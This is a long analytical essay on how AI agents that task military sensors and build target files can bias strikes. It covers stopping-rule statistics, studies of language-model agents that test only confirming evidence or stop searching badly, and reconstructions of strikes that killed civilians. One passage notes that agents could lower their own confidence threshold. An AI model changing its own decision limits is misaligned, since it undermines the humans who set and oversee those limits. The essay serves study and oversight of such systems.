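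There is also a limit on how often a harmless compound can reach the threshold, however long the agent keeps looking. At a harmless compound, the average multiplier for one look is

0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1

On average, then, looking doesn't raise the odds. The odds behave like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, makes only fair bets and can never go into debt. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so a false case corresponds to the gambler reaching 19 dollars. At most 1 gambler in 19 can get there, because if more did and stopped, the average would exceed 1 dollar, which is impossible with fair bets.

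The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this limit, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as extending Markov's inequality, a simpler rule that covers one fixed time, to all stopping times. If a process of this kind starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Here c is 19, so the limit is 1 in 19, or 5.3 percent. The true rate can be lower, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains. For the sensor in the example, it is about 4.4 percent because the odds jump past 19 instead of landing on it.

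A stopping rule does no harm by itself if the model is correct and the looks are independent, and it can save sensor time for other compounds. But it can do harm if either condition fails.

If every later look copies the first, a harmless compound reaches the threshold whenever the first look is a false alarm, which happens 1 time in 5. The agent can do similar damage by assuming the wrong error rate. Suppose a haulage business next door raises the false-alarm rate at this compound to 0.4, while the agent still assumes 0.2. The average multiplier rises from 1 to 1.875, and about a quarter of such compounds would eventually reach 95 percent. If the actual rate were above about 0.58, all of them would reach 95 percent given enough looks. The container question is an extreme case, since an aid worker would produce a positive answer 90 percent of the time.

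A wrong prior can also make the files misleading. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that stopping when the evidence looks good makes conclusions more sensitive to the choice of prior than collecting a fixed amount of evidence does. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 compounds and assumes even odds that each is hostile, when only 100 are. With unlimited independent looks, all 100 would reach the 95 percent threshold, and so would about 40 of the 900 harmless ones. Every file would then give at least a 95 percent probability that the compound was hostile, but 29 percent of the compounds put forward would be harmless. This is consistent with Ville's limit, which caps the share of harmless compounds that reach the threshold but not the share of files that are wrong.

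A model can also leave out the true explanation. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin that came up heads about 63 percent of the time, and compared two false hypotheses, that the chance of heads was 50 percent and that it was 75 percent. The evidence first favoured 75 percent by more than a thousand trillion to one, and later favoured 50 percent about as strongly. Somebody who insisted that one of the two had to be true could have stopped when the evidence strongly favoured the one they preferred.

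They conclude that such data can legitimately show that one hypothesis is wrong, but do not prove the other unless the model is known to be correct. Seeing men with rifles at the compound for a week might rule out an ordinary family home, but it would not establish that the compound is a militia base, because it could be a police post.

Davidovic says language-model agents could change their own threshold. That would weaken the limit further. If an agent lowered its threshold from 95 to 80 percent, a single positive report would be enough to cross it, and at least 1 in 5 harmless compounds would do so.

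### Do language-model agents look for evidence against their own guess?

Researchers have tested how language models gather evidence in puzzles and document searches, but these experiments did not involve military sensors. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's number game for eleven models. In each of 80 games, a model could alternate between guessing the hidden rule and testing a set of numbers for up to 45 turns. The models mostly tested sets that fit their current guess. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, tested about two sets that did not fit its guess for every three that did, and found the rule in 73 percent of games. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, when allowed to reason before answering, tested about one set that did not fit for every seven that did, and found the rule in 41 percent.

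Two kinds of instruction helped. One told the model to pick a feature of its last test and try the opposite. The other told it to look for both the hidden rule and the rule for everything that broke it. These instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent among the six models that wrote out their reasoning first. An agent at the compound could similarly treat "this is a family home" as a separate hypothesis with its own list of signs to look for, which would give it a reason to film the back wall.

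Klayman and Ha's point applies here because the game's hidden rules are generally broad, as Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, and broad rules make contrary tests unusually valuable. The models tested are also older than the ones now available. The study is therefore better evidence that instructions can change how a model searches than that today's agents would search a town badly.

The evidence on stopping is mixed. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write user documentation, cites a study called SeekBench in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. It also cites a finding from *CaRT* (2025) that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found a decisive fact. *CaRT* trains models to know when to stop, which it treats as a separate skill from knowing what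 to ask. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that adopt one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of the run, which can't be detected from the final answer alone.

Other agents keep searching when they have good reason to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text, and asked them separately whether each result was useful. When the tool had failed, the agents correctly called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven chose to stop searching and answer on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one, although it got 114 right when forced to answer.

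Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but their reasons for stopping mostly stayed the same. Three smaller models that knew they had eight actions tended to answer on the eighth, and when the limit doubled, they tended to answer on the sixteenth. One of them, after being told it could answer from memory, often answered before receiving any genuine result. Writing a stopping rule into the instructions worked only partly. The agents reliably stopped based on the evidence only when the surrounding program enforced the rule by leaving them no option but to answer once they had received five useless results in a row. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, to some extent, stopped based on the evidence without being prompted.

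These figures don't apply directly to drones, because a useless search result is different from a negative look. But they make it risky to assume that an agent will stop at 95 percent because it was instructed to. An agent that kept looking until its sensor hours ran out would do little harm if it kept every result, but if it kept only the positives, the extra hours would add more false alarms to the file.

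## What past strikes show about collection choices

The compound is an invented example, but investigators and reporters have reconstructed real strikes that went wrong in similar ways. These cases are good evidence that the choice of what to observe can determine who dies. Because people directed the sensors in nearly all of them, they don't show whether software would choose better or worse.

### Kabul, August 2021

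An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. US forces expected another attack, and a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent it. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the cell mistook an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, for a threat and followed his car around the city.

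During the eight-hour surveillance, the cell made a series of assumptions from the intelligence it had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, told reporters that intelligence had pointed to a white Toyota Corolla. That is one of the most common cars in Kabul, and Ahmadi drove one. Once the cell was following him, ordinary errands looked like preparations for an attack. He and his colleagues loaded containers, which held water. Said gave the example of a bag that alarmed the cell because intelligence had linked a similar one to the airport bombing, but it was just a computer bag.

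Eight hours of video covered the car thoroughly, but it all depended on the same initial identification. If that was wrong, more video could do little to correct it. Ahmadi stopped at the office of the American aid organisation that employed him, and finding out whose office it was would probably have helped more than another hour of filming.

The cell also had a late chance to notice the family. The video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said told reporters that the evidence was easy to miss unless the viewer was looking for it.

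Said, the Pentagon's investigator, attributed the Kabul drone strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). He interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation, and concluded that they sincerely believed they were stopping an attack.

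Said told reporters that he had the same data as the strike team, but that he had weeks to study it and they had hours. Kabul may therefore not have been purely a failure to look, because the cell may already have had some of the evidence that could have cleared Ahmadi. Outsiders can't check this, because the Pentagon classified the full report. Said also withheld the specific intelligence, as The Intercept (2021) points out, so the public doesn't know exactly what the approver heard.

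### Uruzgan, February 2010

In the Afghan province of Uruzgan, people watching a drone's video did notice children, but the warning weakened on its way to the approver.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada began following three vehicles a few miles from an American special forces team. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew their observations. The commander on the ground, who would approve any strike, relied mainly on what the crew told his team by radio.

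*Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (Cloud, 2011, Los Angeles Times) uses a transcript to reconstruct what the Predator's crew said while following the convoy for more than three hours. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign that they were fighters, although civilians pray at dawn too. When the convoy later turned away from the soldiers, it could still be seen as a force trying to outflank them. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering in the area, but it did not identify these vehicles.

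The screeners reported possible children. The crew doubted the report, and the account that reached the ground commander described adolescents who might well be fighters. Helicopters then fired on the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation that year, found that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were heading. He blamed poorly functioning command posts and the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting."

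Longer surveillance might not have helped. The crew read prayer as hostile and a change of direction as a manoeuvre, so more hours would have given them more behaviour to interpret the same way. The screeners had already made the most useful observation, and the commander needed to hear it as they had reported it.

### The Pentagon's civilian-casualty files

The Kabul and Uruzgan strikes were prominent enough to get full investigations, but most reports of civilian deaths get much less. Azmat Khan (2021), in the New York Times investigation *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 Pentagon assessments of such reports from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible.

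The files describe several strikes in which the video could not show what people needed to know before attacking. In November 2015, Americans watching the Iraqi city of Ramadi saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for a fighting position, and aircraft struck it. A later review concluded that the object was a child. The sensor was pointed at the right place, but somebody treated an unidentified object as enough evidence for a strike.

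In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering from the fighting and had killed more than 120 villagers. People gathering in a few buildings at night can look much the same from above whether they are preparing an attack or taking shelter.

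Poor coverage before a strike also made it harder to discover mistakes afterwards. The military relied heavily on its own video to assess reports of civilian deaths. Khan found only one file in which investigators had visited the site and two in which they had interviewed witnesses or survivors. If the camera had arrived shortly before the bomb and a family had stayed indoors throughout, the reviewers would see no civilians, just like the people who approved the strike.

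A headquarters that never sees the families it has killed will record a low error rate. If it uses that rate to judge its surveillance, it will have little reason to spend more sensor time looking for such families.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

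The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from leaks, which largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same day that outdated targeting data might be to blame. Journalists had already suspected this. In *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive*, published a week earlier, Brumfiel and Hurt (2026) had inferred from commercial satellite images that the school was hit during a precise attack on the military complex next door.

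The school building was once part of an Iranian naval base, and satellites had recorded its change of use years before the strike. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reporters and experts found images showing a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. Sensors had observed the school repeatedly, unlike the unwatched back wall of the compound. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* also documents the school's website and years of online presence.

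A U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by 25 Democrats cites press reports that an analyst also noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. But the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. According to the same reports, staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but the database entry did not change. In a separate letter, Kaine (2026), one of the 25, asked the defence secretary why the school had "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

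Those later reviews could have made the target look better supported than it was. If each reviewer only compared the entry with the same old material, the extra checks added no more evidence than copies of a sensor report would.

According to The Washington Post, the DIA's database assigns each potential target a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For Minab, that was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, and a person familiar with the process said the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed them. Updating the entry for a building that nobody planned to strike soon would have been easy to postpone. Three people familiar with the vetting told the paper that once the war began, older targets may not have been reviewed again because of the campaign's speed and scale.

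Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed notices in critical databases warning that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school in Minab. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied this. If this is true, Minab differs from the other cases because the approvers knew the evidence was old and could have asked for another look.

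It is less clear how the building was described in the record. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area but did not know whether officials had confused the two buildings.

Human reviewers would normally look over a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looked odd, they would ask for computer-vision software to compare new satellite images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab. The safeguard depends on a reviewer first becoming suspicious, and a walled building beside a naval base gives little cause for suspicion to someone who hasn't seen the earlier photograph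 without the wall.

A UN fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. That intelligence would presumably have been recent, which is hard to reconcile with a years-old database entry, though both could have contributed. The mission also criticised the failure to update the targeting intelligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and concluded that American forces had acted recklessly.

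The mission also ruled out a stray missile. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

An official explanation could still change this picture. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting of the strike after more than 120 days. CNN's sources said that the military had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. By October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the investigation's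 report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

### AI's role at Minab

American forces used AI heavily in the campaign. The Washington Post reports that the Maven Smart System, drawing partly on Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that the software suggested the school.

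A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that they would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list, and cautioned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but the Post could not determine whether the school was one of them. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI played any role in the strike. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said of the campaign as a whole that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

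Later reports conflict. Albergotti's sources, who are former officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, blame the people who gathered the intelligence and analysed the satellite photographs. The Straits Times, citing a Bloomberg News investigation, reports that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The two accounts could both be right if some people left the record out of date and others then trusted software that repeated it. That is a guess, because the Pentagon has not published what the software did with this building.

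Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake because it can process far more imagery and text than a human team. That is plausible if the software could read the 2019 note or search the web for the school, but software that read only the targeting database would have found the old entry that everyone else found.

### "Where's Daddy?"

The nearest public case of automated cueing comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the Lavender program rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people the army had marked as targets and sent an alert when one of them entered the family home. The army then often bombed the house.

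The alert showed whether the man had arrived, but not who else was inside. Because it was triggered when he came home, strikes tended to happen when his family was likely to be there. Officers told Abraham that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Some also said that bombs hit houses after the target had left, because hours could pass between the alert and the strike and nobody checked again.

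In these accounts, "Where's Daddy?" monitored for one event and alerted an officer when it happened. It did not choose where to look next, as a tasking agent would. Still, the choice of event greatly affected who the strikes endangered. The same tracking could instead have signalled when a man was alone on a road.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian in a statement that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system at issue as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that a target meets the legal requirements. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The statement mostly concerns Lavender. The description of the alerts relies on officers whom Abraham does not name, and the army has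 not published records that would let outsiders check it.

### How the failures differ

| Case | What sensors or staff observed | What was missing | Type of collection failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 2021 | One car for eight hours | An independent check on the driver's identity | Sensors kept following the first guess |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Three vehicles for more than three hours | A faithful account of the children the screeners reported | Contrary evidence weakened before it reached the approver |
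| Ramadi, 2015 | A man dragging an object | A view clear enough to recognise a child | The video could not answer the question |
| Minab, 2026 | A site that became a school years earlier | A current entry in the targeting database | Nobody refreshed the target record |
| "Where's Daddy?", reported in 2024 | A person's arrival at home | Who else was inside, and whether he stayed | The alert depended on a single event |

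Better tasking would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. A clearer view might have saved the child in Ramadi. At Uruzgan, even perfect tasking would have failed if the crew had still softened the screeners' reports. At Minab, a tasking agent could have helped by treating the age of the record as a reason to look again, but only if commanders had waited for the result.

These cases are also a skewed sample. They became public because civilians died and somebody investigated. A strike that followed equally thin surveillance but killed only fighters would rarely get an inquiry, so the cases can't show how often a particular gap leads to a wrong decision. They also provide no comparison between human collection managers and software doing the same job.

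A 2013 study for the US Joint Staff, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, found that misidentification was a leading cause of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In the files Khan examined, the military attributed only 4 percent of incidents to misidentification. At the sites she visited, she judged it a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries there. Some of that difference may come from which sites she could reach, but the military's reliance on its own video would also lead it to undercount misidentification.

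Misidentification includes both cases in which a crew never had a clear view of a family and cases in which it had one but misread it, so neither count measures how often poor collection preceded a death.

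## What the approver can and cannot see

An approver who notices a gap in a target file can ask for another look or delay the strike. Gaps are hard to notice, though, because staff build the file from what the sensors found. Staff could supply everything a basic NATO file requires for the compound without mentioning the back wall.

To detect collection bias, the approver would need to know which requests for observations staff or software refused, which observations found nothing, and when and where there was no sensor coverage. It would also help to know which rival explanations nobody tested, how the tasking agent weighted its questions, and what rule determined when the search ended.

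### What targeting screens show

According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors on one map and puts a yellow box around each possible target that computer-vision models detect. The interface also includes information about friendly forces and civilian populations.

Assembling this picture used to be much harder for staff. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project that produced Maven, said people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the work had involved eight or nine systems.

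A combined map could hide a gap that separate systems would have exposed. An analyst who had to open the intercept system to check on the militia's phone would have found no record of anyone listening, and might have asked why. On a shared map, a silent phone could look the same as one that nobody listened for. This is an inference, because CSIS doesn't say whether or how Maven marks places that no sensor has observed. CSIS's account draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, Maven's main contractor, so Maven could mark these places without outsiders knowing.

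Palantir also makes Target Workbench, an application that the US Air Force uses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the application. Its Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. Users decide how far to search, which data to include and how many times to run the check. The data always include the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected civilian sites.

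Because that list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations, social media images and aid workers' reports. Optional AI tools can scan this material for signs of civilians, and users confirm or reject each detection.

This check comes closer than any other function in these two accounts to addressing missing evidence, because it makes staff search for civilians whom a hunt for rocket crews might overlook. But it searches only data already collected. If no drone filmed the yard and the family has posted nothing online, the check could find nothing, which might reassure an approver. The result also depends on the settings. A search within 50 metres of the compound would miss a clinic 60 metres away. The magazine doesn't report whether the approver sees the search distance, the list of data sources or the detections that users rejected.

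### Shown, inferable and hidden

This table sorts the information an approver would need, based on the two accounts and the compound example. "Inferable" means an alert approver could work it out from the file. "Hidden" means the approver would have to ask somebody or consult other records. Some headquarters may show their approvers more.

| Information | Status | Example at the compound |
|---|---|---|
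| Looks that found something | Shown | Men with rifles at the gate |
| Known civilian sites nearby | Shown, within the distance and data that the user chose | A clinic on the No Strike List |
| Times and places unwatched | Partly inferable | Time stamps show that the video ends at dusk, and the camera angle shows only one side |
| Looks that found nothing | Inferable if the file gives the total number of looks | Three quiet hours between two sightings |
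| Rival explanations never tested | Inferable if the approver thinks of them | Nothing in the file would distinguish a militia base from a police post |
| Looks refused | Hidden, except from the people who requested them | The intercept team was busy elsewhere |
| Weights | Hidden | Questions about civilians counted for 0.2 |
| Stopping rule | Hidden, though many files with almost the same confidence would hint at it | Collection stopped at 95 percent |

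The last three rows are the least certain. Neither account documents Maven or Target Workbench choosing sensor looks, so they don't establish whether the approver would see a tasking agent's refusals, weights or stopping rule. Neither account mentions a display of quiet hours or unwatched places.

Knowing how many looks the drone made can greatly change the approver's estimate. Suppose the file contains the three independent positive looks from the earlier example, which put the probability that the compound is hostile at 99 percent. If the approver learns that the drone made ten looks, asks about the other seven and finds that all were negative, the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000. To discover this, the approver needs to know that there were ten looks, but doesn't need to know anything about the agent's software.

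### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports the military's Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that commanders can lose a choice before they know they had one. In what he calls a "triage trap," AI determines which options reach a commander, who never gets to weigh the rest.

Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, which is over-reliance on a recommendation that a person could check. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it, while a commander in the triage trap sees one target and can only approve or reject it. Talbert's example of automation bias is the Patriot missile crews who in 2003 trusted automated threat warnings over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.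 He classes this as a failure to weigh the evidence properly, because the crews had the contrary observations.

The two problems need different remedies. Training approvers to be sceptical might make them question whether the object in a man's hands is a rifle, but it would do much less to make them think of a second compound that nobody had mentioned. Talbert is mainly concerned with missing targets and courses of action, but his argument also applies to missing evidence about a single target, such as the view from behind the back wall.

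His most concrete example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras and missed a man from the opposing team who left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head down. The software ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. When another sensor later suggested the man had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk.

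The analyst could correct the mistake because the camera had recorded the man, even though the software ranked the feed low. If a tasking agent sends the only drone elsewhere, there is no video to review, and footage taken after someone becomes suspicious may not show who was at the compound that morning.

Talbert offers an argument and an anecdote but does not measure how often this happens. Human staff also filter what reaches a commander, and he accepts that the problem is older than AI. He mainly blames institutions that reward speed. Software may change how easily a commander can find out what was left out. A collection manager who dropped the second compound can explain why if somebody asks. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres, and it could stop people from asking.

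### Do people allow for evidence they know is missing?

An approver who knows a file is incomplete may still misjudge it. Psychologists and economists have studied selection neglect, the tendency to judge the evidence shown without allowing for how it was selected.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked 137 students to predict how many of 20 jurors would favour the plaintiff in each of six legal cases. The jurors had read both sides' arguments, but most of the students had read only one side's arguments or only the background. The instructions repeatedly told these students that the jurors had more information. The arguments added no facts to the background, so students could largely work out what the other side would say.

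Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Those who read both predicted 11.3. When 203 other students watched two of the cases on video, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to nearly 5. In both experiments, students who saw one side were more confident but generally less accurate than those who saw both.

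The researchers attribute that confidence to the consistency of one-sided evidence. If the same is true of target files, an approver who reads only about rifles at the gate could feel more confident than one who also reads about children in the yard.

A fourth experiment, with 149 students, suggests why the bias occurs. Before making their predictions, half of the students rated whether the missing side's arguments would be stronger or weaker than those they had read. This reduced the gap between the two groups' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so the other students probably hadn't thought carefully about the missing side, rather than having dismissed it as weak.

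Enke (2020) tested the same tendency with numbers in *What You See Is All There Is*, paying participants for accuracy. People at a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, but usually not all that disagreed. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

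In one task, a participant who followed the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate was 110. The 74 people in this group estimated about 119 on average. In a comparison group of 38, the computer displayed a 70 for each missing number, and the mean estimate was almost exactly 110.

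Across all eight tasks, people's answers fell on average about halfway between the correct answer and the one they would have given if the missing numbers didn't exist. But about 60 percent of participants were best described as either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them completely. If approvers divide in the same way, how missing evidence is treated could depend on which officer is on duty.

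People in Enke's study ignored the missing numbers even when the computer left numbers out at random, which suggests that many never thought about them. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the error, although the missing ones were just as easy to work out. Practice with feedback on six tasks didn't help, but an on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the error by about half. An approver working through forty looks from several sensors might well have little attention left for the looks the sensors didn't take.

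*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also reports strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

Students and paid volunteers are imperfect substitutes for approvers. An approver has professional training, staff to question and much more at stake than a few euros, all of which could reduce selection neglect. But participants in these experiments had an advantage that approvers often lack. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer selected the numbers, whereas an approver may not know how an agent chose its looks. An approver also can't infer what is behind a wall from the background of the case. The experiments are good evidence that knowing a file is incomplete may not be enough to correct for what is missing, but they don't measure how large the error would be in a headquarters.

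### Do people trust AI advice too much?

Research on military AI has concentrated on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI. The advice was sometimes wrong. In most rounds, participants could then change their answer.

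People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people too trusting. That may be right, but changing an answer was sometimes sensible, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to consider advice, since they got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have achieved 50 percent.

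Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on that. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task, with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education.

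Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also paid attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been thoroughly tested.

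The comparison has weaknesses. The cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They were also students, not officers with experience of approving strikes. Both groups failed to adopt correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which the paper treats as distrust of algorithms. But the number of trials behind that figure is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes many rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's own answer.

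Kahn and colleagues did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. This is the study's most important limitation for an approver with an incomplete file. The easier pictures also contained enough information to check the advice, so a cadet could reject a wrong answer by looking more closely. An approver who has images of only the gate can't check the back wall that way.

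A larger study used serving or former members of a military that has fought with such tools.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments that used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants strongly distrusted the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. In a Carnegie Endowment article (2026), apparently about the same research, one of the researchers writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. The researcher adds that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

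These results count against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. They are less reassuring about sensor tasking, because the approver may not know that software was involved. If an agent chose every look at the compound and an intelligence officer wrote the report, the approver might give the report the greater trust that participants gave to human officers.

The Israeli study also found that features explaining the AI's output reduced distrust, which is useful when the output is sound. But an explanation of why the software flagged the compound would normally describe the evidence it had. It could therefore make the approver more willing to strike without revealing that half the building went unwatched.

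Australian research also suggests that people don't always defer to AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes simulated battles in 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot. It warns that little evidence supports the assumption that AI labels on a screen reduce errors. In another account of simulation research, the Centre reports that people working with an AI aid may give its data no weight. So even if an agent found the family behind the wall, the approver might disregard the finding.

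### Do experienced approvers ask what was not covered?

Experienced commanders may object that they know a drone can't see through a roof, that they know video has a start and an end, and that they can ask their staff questions. Approvers also have lawyers, whom NATO expects to request specific intelligence. On this view, laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem because they leave out the conversation in which somebody would ask about what the video doesn't show, such as a building's back wall.

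Some commanders have been cautious about what they could not see. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2010 he flew one of two F-16s escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan. Gunmen fired on the convoy from a town, and the rules allowed him to bomb their positions, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians in nearby buildings. A gunship dealt with the gunmen 15 minutes later.

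Approval can also be slow and demanding. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told the magazine that early in the war in Afghanistan, the four-star general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. This requirement gives staff a strong reason to search for civilians.

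However, neither man's account shows that approvers routinely ask about coverage. Cantwell could see the town and had another way to protect the convoy. Deptula described strict limits on acceptable harm, but those limits are only as good as the evidence about who is present. The Pentagon files that Khan examined came from the same air war as Deptula's 45-day example, and they include strikes on families that the video had not shown.

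In a better test, researchers would give serving approvers realistic target files with deliberate gaps, let them question their staff, and count how many asked about the gaps. Brenner, Enke, Horowitz and their colleagues did not do this in their experiments, and the published summaries of the Israeli study do not describe such a test.

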